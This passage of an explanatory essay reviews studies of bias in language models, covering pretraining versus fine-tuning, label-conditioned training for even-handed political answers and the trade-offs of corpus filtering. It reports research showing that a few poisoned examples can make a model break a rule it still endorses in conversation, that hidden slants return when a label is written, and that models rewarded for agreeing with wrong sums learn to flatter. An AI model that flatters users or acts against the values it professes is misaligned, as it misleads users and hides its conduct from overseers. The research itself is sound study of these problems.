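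The fine-tuning data explained most of the bias. A 10% rise in the share of women's biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the rate at which the program recognised women relative to men. But when Steed and colleagues balanced the number of men and women in each occupation, the pretrained model's bias hardly changed. They suggest that the counts are only a proxy for the contexts in which the words appear, which stayed the same. Pretraining did matter in one respect, since simple changes to the fine-tuning data reduced bias only in models without pretraining.

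In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) warn against concluding that bias in a pretrained model is harmless. They tested four next-token models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, such as "he", that could refer to one of them. They measured how much the pronoun's gender affected which occupation a model chose. Across 40 occupations, the biases in the models' raw probabilities correlated at 0.94 or higher with the biases in their answers to explicit questions. No prompt designed to reduce bias worked consistently.

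That correlation is less surprising than it sounds, because prompting leaves a model's parameters unchanged. The correlation also measures the pattern of bias, not its size. In Llama 3 70B, asking the question explicitly reduced the average bias from 22% to 10%, but the same occupations still leaned towards the same gender. Comparing models before and after instruction training tests the hypothesis more directly. That training reduced bias only partly, and for Mistral and Falcon the patterns of bias before and after training had a correlation above 0.98.

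Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping the fine-tuning data. They trained OLMo 7B and T5 11B each on its own instruction examples and on the other's, then tested for 32 *cognitive biases*, which are systematic errors of judgement such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction examples. Grouping by pretrained base was still loose, scoring 0.104 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but grouping by instruction data scored only 0.028. Publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral gave the same result.

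Fine-tuning still had a large effect. On a test of whether a believable conclusion makes an argument seem valid, both base models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32, and the directions mostly stayed the same when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two models' fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out a bias whose direction depended on the base model. The two models also differ in design, so their training text may not fully explain the difference in direction.

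The studies are compatible if the kind of later training matters. Fine-tuning for a single task with many labelled examples can determine most of a model's bias on that task, while general instruction training leaves more of the bias from pretraining in place.

### Training for even-handed political answers

One way to correct a political lean is to train on text that leans the other way, as the Grokipedia experiment did in effect, but the opposing lean must be the right size to cancel the original. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to get balanced answers by training only on slanted examples, with the slant labelled.

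Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training answers from four political positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Progressive answers gave good arguments for progressive claims and poor ones for conservative claims, and conservative answers did the reverse. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 6,300 examples, each beginning with a description of the position behind it. They then tested the model with a description that was not in the training data, "unbiased", which specified equal rigour towards all political views.

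The test used 1,350 pairs of requests that approached a topic from opposite sides. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded whether the model had treated the two sides equally.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Slanted examples, no labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Slanted examples, labels assigned at random | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Slanted examples, correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

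The results from the model with random labels show that extra words in the prompt were not enough and the labels had to match the answers. Correct labels recovered 15 of the 32 points lost because of the slanted examples. They did not make the model more even-handed than it was at the start, so the method limits the damage from slanted data. The grader and the model that wrote the training answers are closely related, and Harris and colleagues treat the numbers only as an indication of the direction of the effect.

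When the researchers gave the trained model other labels, its slant changed with the label. The training had therefore linked the slant to a description without removing it, so anyone who can write the label can bring the slant back. A model can learn to associate a string of letters with unreliable definitions in much the same way.

A second experiment rewarded Qwen2.5 7B for agreeing with users' sums, including wrong ones, as preference training sometimes does. With labels describing how easily the evaluator was swayed, the model approved 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% without labels. But three of the nine training runs showed no such improvement.

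### Telling removal from covering

A model that behaves normally on the prompts used in training may still be biased, so a better test uses situations that the training did not include. In an early example, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that further pretraining on cleaner text made models less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but that they could still do so when prompted. Models can also be tested in another language, and 2026 models still answer questions about China differently in Chinese and English.

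Another test is to continue training on unrelated material, which may bring back a disposition that post-training has only hidden. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their post-trained models on 728 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates of misaligned choices stayed about where post-training had left them. This is some evidence that post-training did more than hide the disposition. But post-training had lowered the rate of the model trained only on ordinary text from 45% to just about 35%, so even a full return to the earlier rate would have been a small change.

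In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found, using models of up to 110 billion parameters, that asking a model about its values is a weak test. In their invented setting, a model chooses which ship to send on a trading run. Before fine-tuning, the largest model read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who followed a charter of fair rules. It then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the choice that followed the charter also made the most money. When the charter and profit conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

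The researchers repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that put profit ahead of the charter. The model now followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who relied on interviews would have missed the change.

This is consistent with the persistence Tice and colleagues found, because their post-training contained no examples chosen to favour misaligned behaviour. Baines and colleagues also found that training on text about a rule was a poor substitute for fine-tuning on examples of it. For two rules that appeared only in the earlier text, the largest model's compliance rose from 19% to 53%.

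The most informative test would compare a corrected model with one that had never learned the bias. Suppose both give biased answers 5% of the time, and each is then trained on 100 biased examples. If the corrected model's rate rises to 40% and the other's to 10%, the correction left some trace of the bias. If both rise to 10%, the correction probably removed it. This test requires pretraining a second model on different text, which is one reason to use models that take little compute to train, like those in the BabyLM study.

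### The case against filtering

Filtering seems the most direct remedy, since a model cannot learn from text it never sees, but it may also remove knowledge. Li and colleagues cite a study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at answering questions in most subjects. Filters also remove harmless pages. Tice and colleagues designed theirs to catch all 230 sample documents about AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with people, and it also removed a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on making professional contacts. They accepted such mistakes for the experiment but think the filter is probably unsuitable for commercial models.

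Filtering a corpus can introduce a new bias. BERT models trained to detect abusive comments, for example, have flagged harmless sentences containing words such as "gay". A developer who filtered a corpus with such a model would delete some ordinary writing by and about gay people, and such writing would make up a smaller share of what remained.

Filtering can also leave a model less able to recognise the kinds of text it was not trained on. In the 4chan experiment, models got steadily better at identifying toxic text as they were trained on more of it. Tice and colleagues found that a model trained with little text about AI scored higher on traits such as narcissism than one trained on ordinary text. They think the model understood the role of an AI poorly and so answered closer to chance. Similarly, a model trained without racist pamphlets may fail to recognise their arguments in a user's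 draft.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as biased. Adding gender-swapped copies of its text moves a corpus towards an even split between men and women, but most American nurses are women. Sivakumar and colleagues count any effect of a pronoun on the choice of occupation as bias, even where the sentence leaves the answer open and employment figures would make one occupation more likely. Harris and colleagues use a grading scheme from Anthropic, and their "unbiased" label mentions only progressive and conservative views, not other political divisions. Equal rigour towards both sides is also a questionable goal when one side is wrong about a fact.

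The same methods would work for a government that wanted models to favor its own account. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could use any technique for shaping a model's values, and they leave open which values developers should choose.
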